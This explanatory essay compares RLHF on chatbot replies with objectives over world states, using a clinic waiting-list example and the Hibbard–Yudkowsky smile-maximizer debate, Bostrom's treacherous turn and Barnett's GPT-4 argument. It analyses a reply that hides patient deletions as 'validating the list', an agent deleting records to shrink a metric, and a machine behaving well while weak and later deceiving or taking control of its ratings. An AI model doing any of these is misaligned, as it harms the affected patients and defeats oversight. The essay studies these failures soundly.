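# Rating chatbot replies versus specifying goals over world states

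## What a rater of replies judges, and what a goal over world states ranks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from people. They compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that this network predicts people will rate highly. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and Atari video games. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI said in its announcement was trained using RLHF. For a chatbot, people compare pieces of text.

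Writers on the dangers of AI had long worried about a different sort of system, one that pursues an objective across the whole world. In a stock example, a machine's makers tell it to make people smile, and it produces smiles by means nobody wanted. Such a machine has a goal over world states, an objective that ranks conditions of the world regardless of the actions that bring them about. A world state here is the condition of everything outside the system at a given time, including the parts no one observes.

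Chatbots trained with RLHF mostly do what their users ask. Whether this shows that the old worry was mistaken depends on what a person judges when rating a reply, so the details of the rating procedure matter.

### From two replies to a reward

Let x be a prompt, such as a clinic manager's question about how to shorten a waiting list. The language model writes two replies, y₁ and y₂. A paid rater, usually called a labeller, reads both and picks the one they prefer. A single choice doesn't show how strongly the labeller prefers that reply, but engineers can use many thousands of choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, r(x, y).

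The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two replies. Then

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two replies have equal scores, the labeller has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring reply, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. A score of 8 has no meaning on its own, because the probabilities depend only on the gap. As Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

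Engineers fit the network by minimizing the average of −log P over the labellers' choices. If the network scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other, the loss for that comparison is 0.31; if it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Fitting pushes two replies' scores further apart the more labellers agree on which is better, so the scores stay close when labellers split.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the assumption behind these ratings, which is that each reply has a hidden value and people's choices are noisy measurements of it. If half the labellers strongly like blunt answers and the other half strongly dislike them, a blunt reply and a gentler one get nearly equal scores, just as they would if no labeller had a preference.

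In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Call the model in training π and the model it started from π₀. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts and over the replies that π writes to them. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for pieces of text have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments. It learned from particular texts, and hard optimization against it can produce replies that score well but that no labeller would like. This is one form of reward hacking, which means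 getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

The classic case, by now a piece of history, is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3 in early 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The training went as follows:

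1. Labellers wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies each. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model learned from these.
3. The fine-tuned model then practised on 31,000 prompts against the reward model, with no human in the loop.

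Labellers preferred the replies of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points), or 71% (± 4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers also preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences, so the models had not merely learned the quirks of the 40 people who produced it.

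These are strong results for what they measure, which is how often a reader of text likes one text more than another. Some of the other checks had firmer ground under them. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time against GPT-3's 41%, and a labeller can settle that by looking at the two texts. The preference data was noisier: labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (That this nearly equals the 73% above is a coincidence.)

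By 2026 RLHF had become one of several training stages. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes imitation first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks, and then a general round for human-style alignment. The RLHF stage doesn't need new human labels, since *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, took all its rewards from an existing public reward model.

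### A reward for the state of a room

The older kind of reinforcement learning rewards states of the world rather than replies. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, without anyone rating the decision to switch the heater on.

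Write sₜ for the state at step t. The thermostat's objective is then to maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]

which is the expected sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory, meaning the entire sequence of actions and the states they lead to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. With γ = 0.5 it counts for about a thousandth. The expectation runs over everything that could happen: the policy (the rule that picks actions) chooses, the world responds according to its own dynamics, the policy chooses again.

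Lambert's general formula also lets the reward depend on the action, as r(sₜ, aₜ). A strict goal over world states leaves the action out. Two ways of reaching the same room temperature therefore earn the same reward, and anything objectionable about one of them affects the reward only if it shows up in the state and r depends on it.

At 65°F, the reward is zero whether the heater goes on or stays off, but switching it on is right because it leads to warmer states later. An optimizer of this kind therefore chooses actions for their later results. This is harmless in a thermostat, but the classic warnings start from the same property in a machine that can do more than flip one switch. A real thermostat also computes its reward from a sensor reading rather than from the room itself, so a candle under the sensor would produce the reward even while the room stayed cold.

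### The two objectives side by side

| | Chatbot under reply-level feedback | Agent with a goal over world states |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the score | One reply to one prompt: r(x, y) | Every state along the trajectory: Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) |
| When the episode ends | As soon as the reply is complete | After many actions, or never |
| Who acts on the world | The reader, if anyone does | The system, through tools or a body |
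| What the rater sees | The prompt and the text | Perhaps there is no rater, only a measurement |
| How far ahead the optimization looks | To the last word of the reply | As far as γ and the length of the episode allow |

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They treat preference training as a degenerate decision problem with one state, the prompt, and one step, after which it always ends. An agent acts over many steps in a world whose full state it cannot see. At each step it receives an observation and outputs either text or a tool command, and the state of the world then changes, partly at random.

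The contrast holds even though a language model writes its reply as a sequence of actions, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) formalizes writing this way. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action appends a token. The model can plan in this setting, in the sense that an early sentence may prepare for a later one that labellers like. But the states contain only text, not the clinic or its patients, so the planning is only about the text. Engineers also don't usually discount from one token to the next. Lambert notes that implementations normally set the discount factor γ to 1, so that the whole reply counts as a single action.

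Lambert allows that one can model conversations of several turns with a longer horizon, and the optimization can then influence the user's next message. A chatbot rewarded only at the end of a long conversation would already fall somewhere between a system rated on single replies and one given a goal over world states.

Human feedback does not have to be about text. In the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, people compared short clips of behaviour (segments of trajectories), and the system learned a reward from those comparisons. Developers decide what raters see, and in practice they still mostly show them text. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, observe that current alignment methods essentially compare two text outputs for one short input. The *Rufus-Air* team left agent prompts out of its RLHF stage because the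 reward model did not reliably detect whether an answer satisfied complex constraints. This is only one recipe, but it is a fairly direct admission that a learned reward can stop being useful when the constraints are complex.

The "who acts" row needs a qualification. Zhang and colleagues model text as output that leaves the outside world unchanged, so that only tool commands can change it. This is fine as a modelling convenience but false of actual replies, since people act on what they read. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a reply's usefulness depends on its real-world consequences, which come about through the user's decisions after reading it. They write the user's benefit as a discounted sum of rewards over world states, the same form as the thermostat's objective, with the human taking the actions.

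A conscientious labeller who wants to reward helpful replies has to forecast what the reader will do and how it will turn out. A rating based on such a forecast is foresight feedback. It can be unreliable because the labeller may know too little to forecast well. The labeller's main source of information is also often the reply itself, so a reply that makes the future sound better than it will be can get a higher rating.

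InstructGPT's labellers could not see the setting in which a prompt or reply would appear. Early in the project, the researchers asked them to mark replies as potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labellers could answer these from the text alone, but the ratings largely left out what effects the text would have when people used it.

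### Three plans for a waiting list

A hypothetical clinic has 400 people waiting for treatment. Its manager asks a chatbot how to shorten the list, and the chatbot might give any of three replies.

Plan A adds evening sessions. The clinic treats 150 people and the waiting list falls to 250. A labeller finds the reply sensible but unexciting and gives it 8 out of 10.

Plan B, stated plainly in the reply, is to remove from the list the 280 people who didn't answer one letter from the clinic. This cuts the list to 120. The labeller is appalled and rates the reply 2.

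Plan C is the same as Plan B, except that the reply calls it "validating the list". Administrators use that phrase for the legitimate job of removing duplicate entries and people who no longer need an appointment. The labeller reads it that way, sees a much shorter list at no cost, and gives the reply a 9.

| Plan | Rating of the reply | People on the list afterwards | People treated |
|---|---|---|---|
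| A: add sessions | 8 | 250 | 150 |
| B: strike off 280, and say so | 2 | 120 | 0 |
| C: strike off 280, "validating the list" | 9 | 120 | 0 |

The order by rating is C, A, B. The order by length of list is B and C tied, then A. The order by number treated is A, then B and C tied.

In judging Plan B, the labeller applied, without being asked, an unwritten rule that people should not lose their treatment over one unanswered letter. A reward model trained on many such ratings will learn something like that rule, which the length of the list does not reflect. Human ratings convey many of the obvious unstated conditions on a request, and this should reassure anyone who fears that machines will miss them.

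The labeller misjudges plan C by applying the same values as before to a wrong prediction of what will happen. If one rating point equals one unit of reward in the formulas, labellers choose C over A 73% of the time and A over B 99.8% of the time.

Training on those rewards with the drift penalty has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). If the starting model gives the three replies equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives C 73% of the time, A 27%, and B less than 0.1%. Weakening the penalty by setting β to 0.25 raises C to 98%. Strengthening it by setting β to 5 lowers C to 48% and raises A to 40%, but it also raises B to 12%. The penalty keeps the model close to how it wrote before training. It contains no information about the clinic, so it does not depend on whether a change in wording is harmless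 or causes 280 people to lose their place.

A better-informed labeller would help much more. A labeller who asked what "validating" involved here would give C a 2 as well. The ratings would then put A first, with B and C tied behind it, which matches the order by number of people treated. This is consistent with the RLHF formulas. Ratings of replies can track outcomes whenever the rater can foresee them, which is possible for a great many everyday questions.

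While the system only writes replies, a bad reply does no harm until somebody carries it out. The manager has to read Plan C, believe it and give the order. She may ask which 280 people it means, and a clerk who opens the files may find an urgent referral among them. These people see parts of the world that the labeller never saw, and any of them can stop the plan. This is not much of a guarantee, because a manager with a target to meet may be happy not to ask.

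To carry out the plan itself, the system needs a scaffold, the software that turns a language model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Here the scaffold connects the model to the clinic's booking database.

B and C then both amount to 280 deletions. The wording no longer affects the patients and appears only in the summary that the system writes afterwards. If a labeller gives that summary 9 out of 10, the rating comes after the deletions have taken effect, and it reinforces them. Reading the log of actions would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the basic actions in a long sequence can each look benign, and removing one patient who did not answer a letter is something clerks do every week.

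The system can also choose from more plans. If it is rewarded for a short list, it can do better than 120 by deleting all 400 records, which reduces the list to zero. A labeller would immediately reject a reply that proposed this, but the plan scores highest for a system that optimizes the measured length of the list.

How far ahead the system looks also matters. Suppose the reward each month is minus the number of people on the list, no new patients arrive, and Plan A treats its 150 people within the first month. Under Plan B, 200 of the 280 people go back to their doctors and rejoin the list in the fourth month, raising it to 320. Over three months Plan B scores much higher, with a total of −360 against −750, but Plan A has the higher total from the ninth month onwards. If the rewards are summed indefinitely, Plan B scores higher with a discount factor of 0.7 a month (−629 against −833),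 and Plan A scores higher with a factor of 0.9 (−2,500 against −2,658). With the same reward, whether the agent treats patients or deletes them therefore depends on the discount factor, which an engineer may have chosen to keep training stable.

Taking a longer view does not always correct the ranking. Plan A wins here only because the 200 people return and are counted on the list again. If they give up, pay for treatment elsewhere, or die, the list stays at 120 and Plan B wins at every discount factor. Rewarding the clinic for people treated would put Plan A first again among these three plans. But it would rank a fourth plan above all of them, in which the clinic fills its sessions with the quickest cases and leaves the sickest patients waiting.

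## The smile-maximizing machine: Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The smile-maximizing machine comes from a serious proposal for keeping AI safe. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected governing them by fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a machine would search them for loopholes like a very clever lawyer. He wanted the machines to learn how to behave, with built-in values guiding the learning.

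Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces the behaviour that led to it and unhappiness discourages it. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions would count as values too.

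RLHF has much the same two stages as Hibbard's proposal, but its reward model scores a reply, while Hibbard's recognizer scores people, whatever the machine has done to them. Like a thermostat, a machine built Hibbard's way acts to change what its sensor reads, in this case people's faces, so it has a goal over world states.

Hibbard saw some of the danger himself and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted it to value each person, as a mother values each of her children. The article doesn't explain how to express this as a reward, but in 2006 he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would never increase the machine's reward.

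Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. On a mailing list in May 2003, he wrote that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine that valued happy faces and voices. Hibbard (2003) answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and meaningful work. A baby at first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and the attachment grows richer as the baby learns. Hibbard added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world gave him no reason to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

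Three years later Yudkowsky put the objection into a draft book chapter, with smiley faces in place of the mannequins. He asked whether a machine with such values and enough power would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's example was contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

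How well this reply works depends on what goes wrong in the story. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* describes two failures. The machine may learn the wrong concept of a smile, or it may learn the right concept and then produce smiles by force.

### Learning the wrong concept

The essay opens its argument with a story about US Army researchers, which Yudkowsky says he could never trace to a source. They trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees without tanks. It then classified another 100 photos correctly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect clouds. The extra 100 photos couldn't reveal this because they came from the same cloudy and sunny days.

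Yudkowsky then turns to smiles, with a training set of eleven pictures. Three smiles are labelled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. The machine becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new, unlabelled things, including two nanofactories, which can build objects molecule by molecule, and two molecular smiley faces. The table compares two concepts the machine might have learned.

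| What the machine sees | Label in training | Concept 1: a smiling human face | Concept 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | negative | negative | negative |
| 1 new smile | none | positive | positive |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | negative | **positive** |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | negative | negative |

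Both concepts fit every label on the eleven training pictures. Hibbard wants the first one, but nothing in the pictures indicates that.

An enormous number of concepts fit the labelled pictures. If pictures are black and white and two pixels on a side, there are 2⁴ = 16 of them, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling eleven of the pictures leaves five unlabelled, so 2⁵ = 32 of those ways agree with all the labels. The essay's pictures are 256 pixels on a side, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number. No realistic amount of labelling narrows this down to one. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others when both fit the data, determines which concept it learns.

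This argument applies to every learner, including children, who do acquire the concept of a smile from a modest number of examples. The huge numbers show only that the labels alone don't determine which concept a learner acquires. We can find out whether a given learner's bias resembles ours only by building the learner and testing it.

*Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) answers part of Hibbard's charge of contradiction. It agrees that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since any program can do that by checking whether two pictures are identical. But being able to tell them apart doesn't mean the program will classify them as its makers intended. In the tank-detector story, the army could have used the same photos and labels to train a detector for cloudy days, and a network that learned to find tanks would then have seemed stupid.

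In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) accepted that the machine has to classify things as people do, and thought it would. People largely agree about what is human, he argued, because otherwise they couldn't understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with them if its classifications are reinforced when they match people's. Engineers now fit reward models in much the same way.

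By then Hibbard had given up hard-wired values. In a 2004 paper, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his first reply in the same exchange (2006), Hibbard proposed two learning processes that run side by side. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's expressions of agreement. The other learns how to act, reinforced by human happiness as the first process currently defines it. The machine would therefore keep learning what happiness is as the world changed.

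Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He wrote that the machine could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp their approval instead of smiley faces. The wording of the 2004 proposal makes this possible because the agreement has to come from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the process that needs correcting also decides whose corrections count. If it mistakes the speakers for people, it will count their chirps as evidence that it was right.

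He also argued that the corrections would come too late. While the machine is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they aren't smiles. Once it can make them, they outnumber the frowns of its programmers. This argument is persuasive if the machine learns only from things it has produced, but people can label a drawing or a description of a molecular smiley face long before anyone can build one. Yudkowsky answers in the essay that we haven't imagined most of the borderline cases. He mentions Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine what to do about her, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

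### Learning the right concept and using force

Suppose the machine's concept of a smile covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. According to the essay, the machine will please its programmers for as long as that is its only way to get smiles. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it will remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies.

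The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the better-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016) quotes his examples, in which a machine given the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, and one given the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom calls this a perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the stated goal in a way the machine's makers would hate. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, suggests that designers overlook these routes because they hear "making people smile" and think of jokes, their own habits of mind having already filtered out the paralysis.

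Many readers have found the story silly. The reviewer in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) thought that a machine that did this sounded dumb rather than superintelligent. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), went further and called the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent. This is Hibbard's complaint again, but it does not work against a machine that uses force, because a paralysed smile is still a smile and the machine has misclassified nothing. In her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace answers the objection that a clever machine would know what we meant. She says it does know, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant.

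Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made roughly the right distinction in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He thought a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions. Such a machine might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, he thought, but it wouldn't do so because it confused smiling faces with happy people.

Hibbard's richer model of the world doesn't help here either. His machine would learn that family life and freedom make people happy, and it would promote them only as long as they were the most effective way it had found to produce smiles. A better model would also include facts about facial nerves, which could give the machine a more effective way. Hibbard's remark about his wife is persuasive because he cares about her as well as the sound of her voice, but his proposal gives the machine only the equivalent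 of the sound as a goal.

A more accurate smile recognizer would therefore fix the first failure but not the second. A perfect recognizer would reject every mannequin but still give the highest score to a face paralysed in a smile. Similarly, counting the clinic's waiting list more carefully wouldn't stop a system from deleting patients from the list.

The machine arguably had the wrong concept after all, because Hibbard wanted people to be happy and a smile was only a sign of it. Designers might therefore repair the second failure by giving the judge more to evaluate than the face, such as how the smile came about, whether the person agreed to it and what else changed in the world. A judge with this information and ordinary human standards would score paralysis very low. But its concept would have to be right about nearly everything people care about, over every plan that a powerful machine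 could find, which makes the problem of wrong concepts much larger.

### Good behaviour while weak

Yudkowsky's claim that the machine would seem to work at first is more relevant to present-day evidence than his example of molecular smiley faces. A smile-maximizer that can't yet force people to smile has to tell jokes and be useful, as a machine that cared about people would.

Suppose an observer thinks a machine is equally likely to value people's happiness or to value smiles, however it gets them. If each kind of machine would behave well on 99% of days while it is weak, each good day multiplies the odds between the two by 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the odds are still even after a thousand good days. The observer has learned that the machine is competent, but has learned almost nothing about what it would do with more power.

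In an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this later change in behavior a "treacherous turn" and describes two routes to it. A machine may behave well on purpose, to gain strength or its makers' trust, or it may have nothing to hide until it has a new idea. In his example of the second route, the goal is to make a project's sponsor happy. For years the machine gives helpful answers and makes money, which increasingly satisfies the sponsor. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that it could achieve its goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Earlier tests of its honesty would not have found a hidden plan, because it had not yet formed one.

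A reader commenting under the essay argues that deliberate deception would come to dominate. Suppose pleasing the programmers yields 1,000 smiles a day for ten years, or about 3.7 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁸ artificial faces after that has an expected value of a billion smiles, so a machine that simply adds up smiles would spend those ten years protecting that chance. As at the clinic, the result depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 a day, a smile ten years away counts for about 10⁻¹⁶ of a smile today, so the expected billion is worth almost nothing and pleasing the programmers is the better policy. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky specified a discount factor, and the argument for deception works only if the machine discounts future smiles slowly enough.

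Agar is more optimistic about the early period. He says that Bostrom's thought experiments show only that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping out humanity, we could do little to stop it. They don't make it likely that progress in AI will produce such a goal. He also expects machines to acquire agency (the capacity to make and carry out plans in the world) by degrees, and thinks this gives people ample protection. His first point seems right. The second is more doubtful, because gradual progress protects people only if clumsy agents reveal what capable ones will want, and Bostrom's sponsor could have reasoned the same way.

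Weak systems can still provide evidence if some shortcuts are within their abilities. A smile-maximizer with a printer could hold photographs of smiling people up to its own camera, which would show its makers early, and with little harm done, that it prioritized the camera's reading over the people. Deleting 400 rows from a clinic's database is another shortcut that doesn't require nanotechnology. So the claim that such a machine would seem to work while weak isn't true in general, though it holds where every shortcut is still out of reach or where the machine can detect that somebody is watching. A record of good behavior is weak evidence if the system never had a shortcut available, and much stronger evidence if it had shortcuts and didn't take them.

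### The language model's answer

If asked whether tiny molecular smiley faces would be a good way to make people smile, a current chatbot will say no and give sensible reasons. Critics of *Magical Categories* think this plainly refutes it. They also cite Yudkowsky's joke in the paper comparing Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Neural networks have since become very good at chess, although the strongest programs usually combine them with search.

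The chatbot's answer is strong evidence against the first failure. The essay places the real difficulty in communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully delineate. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want and not to care. That fits the machine that uses force and his 2006 remark that an AI doesn't get to look over its code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing, but it doesn't fit the sentence about communication very well. Text and human ratings have conveyed such boundaries far better than a reader of the essay in 2008 would have expected, and Hibbard's confidence in human consensus looks better than it did.

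The molecular smiley is a poor test case now, though. The essay's example depends on the machine never having seen one in training. Language models learn from public text, which includes years of argument about this example, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how they would judge cases nobody has discussed. A judge that answers questions well may also fail when an optimizer searches for designs it scores highly. If the judge is wrong about one design in a million, a person who asks it a few questions will probably never notice. An optimizer that tries ten million designs will find about ten errors, and it will choose one of them if the judge scores it above every real smile.

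The critics' opponents also reply that nobody trained the chatbot to maximize smiles. Its makers trained it to produce outputs that raters score highly, and raters would mark down a reply in favour of molecular smileys. A model that cared only about its ratings would therefore give the same answer as a model that cared about people. The critics can fairly respond that a model must grasp the concept to predict which answer raters prefer. Both sides are right, because they are talking about different failures. The answer shows that the model has the concept, but not what it would do with power.

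We can't safely assume that the chatbot pursues high ratings, either, since a reward can shape a model's habits without becoming its goal. If a model did pursue them, the counterpart of paralysing faces would be to take control of the ratings or of the people who give them. A system that writes one reply and stops has little opportunity to do either. Its good record resembles the young smile-maximizer's in that the forceful option was hardly ever available.

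The modern reply shows that engineers can build something useful without giving it Hibbard's kind of goal, as they did with chatbots. It is less reassuring when engineers use a learned judge to reward an agent for the state of the world, as in schemes that base rewards on measurements of people's lives. Whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the values for such an agent is a separate dispute, but much depends on what information the judge receives. If it receives a camera image of a face paralysed in a smile, it may correctly report a smile. It would reject a written plan to paralyse eight billion faces, but it could miss the same plan if it received only thousands of routine medical and administrative steps.

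## GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes: Barnett's argument and the replies to it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it mostly did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Readers who remembered the stories about genies and smile-maximizers began asking whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now consider their problem easier. By then the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger usually replied on its behalf.

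The exchange kept going in a circle. Critics said MIRI had expected machines to lack common sense. The MIRI writers gave the answer familiar from the smiley-face dispute, that a smart machine would understand people's wishes and not care. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thought both sides had skipped a step. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued roughly as follows:

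1. MIRI writers described a problem they called value identification, or value specification. To solve it, someone has to produce a function that takes an outcome and returns how good that outcome is.
2. They said this would be hard because human values are complex, and they treated it as an important part of making advanced AI safe.
3. People have to be able to consult the function. A system that merely understands human values doesn't qualify, because it might lie or stay silent when someone asks it.
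4. GPT-4 comes close to qualifying. Anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's.
5. An ordinary person's judgment is a fair standard, because MIRI's own essays were about capturing the judgments people already make.
6. So this part of the problem has proved easier than MIRI writers said, and they should think the whole problem somewhat easier too.

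The third step separates Barnett from earlier critics. An employee who knows which invoices are fake can't help an auditor until she identifies them. GPT-4 outputs usable answers to moral questions, partly because RLHF raters prefer sensible answers to evasive ones.

Barnett begins by asking readers not to conclude that he thinks MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that value identification is completely solved. Many readers attributed the claim about MIRI to him anyway, and a year later he blamed his own careless wording.

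### What the MIRI writers had said

The second step is a historical claim, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that produces any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks the device to move her away from the centre. An explosion does that and kills her. If he adds the condition that she survives, she might survive with terrible burns, so he would need more conditions to cover everything else he cares about. Yudkowsky says that all the judgments the user would make could fit in a long but finite message. Barnett takes this to mean that the task was to get a person's existing judgments into the wish, which supports his fifth step.

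Soares told a similar story in a 2017 talk, using the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was everything Mickey had left out of the broom's objective. He distinguished getting the objective right from making the system pursue it, and said critical work remained on both. In a 2016 paper, he had written that it would not be easy to safely extract preferences from a model of a human.

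In the discussion under Barnett's post, Soares pointed to the abstract of that same paper, which warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, raises both worries within a few paragraphs, using the example of a system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps test subjects. It says that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and that working out those intentions would not be enough. It compares the machine to people who know what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives.

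Judging by this record, the MIRI writers expected both parts to be hard. Barnett is right that they did not always treat making a system care as the whole difficulty but, as they point out, they had said that a system wouldn't care by default.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, the length of the shortest program that could state them). This complexity matters because it determines how much information has to get into an AI's goals. He added that the essay's example isn't about an AI, a claim at least one long-time reader found implausible.

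GPT-4 is consistent with the claim that human values are complex, since nobody has found a short formula for what people want and a large neural network is a very long program. But long programs are now easier to get, because training on text and ratings produces them without anybody writing out the conditions about mothers and buildings. The inference from "human values are complex" to "a function for them will be hard to build" therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2007.

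Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerously capable, too late for anyone to use them as judges. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability before it could match people at science in general, and that seeing this happen changed some of their models.

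### Why the MIRI writers were unmoved

Soares said he only partly understood why GPT-4's answers were supposed to matter. He put "picking something worth optimizing for" at less than a fifth of the whole problem, and he did not think GPT-4 had succeeded even at that part.

His example was Alice, a woman in labour who needs to get to hospital but whose car has a flat tyre. A model that suggests calling an ambulance has given the right answer, but Soares thought the hard part of value specification was finding concepts that stay good when something powerful optimizes for them. He recalled an older idea of Yudkowsky's about a system that is uncertain whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. The system can find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether it gets a thumbs-up. Plan C at the clinic, which removed 280 patients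 from the waiting list and called this "validating" the list, could be used for this test.

Barnett asked Soares to predict something of this kind that people can do but models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the model to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that such machines should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. The test seems to measure philosophical originality more than judgment, and most people would fail it.

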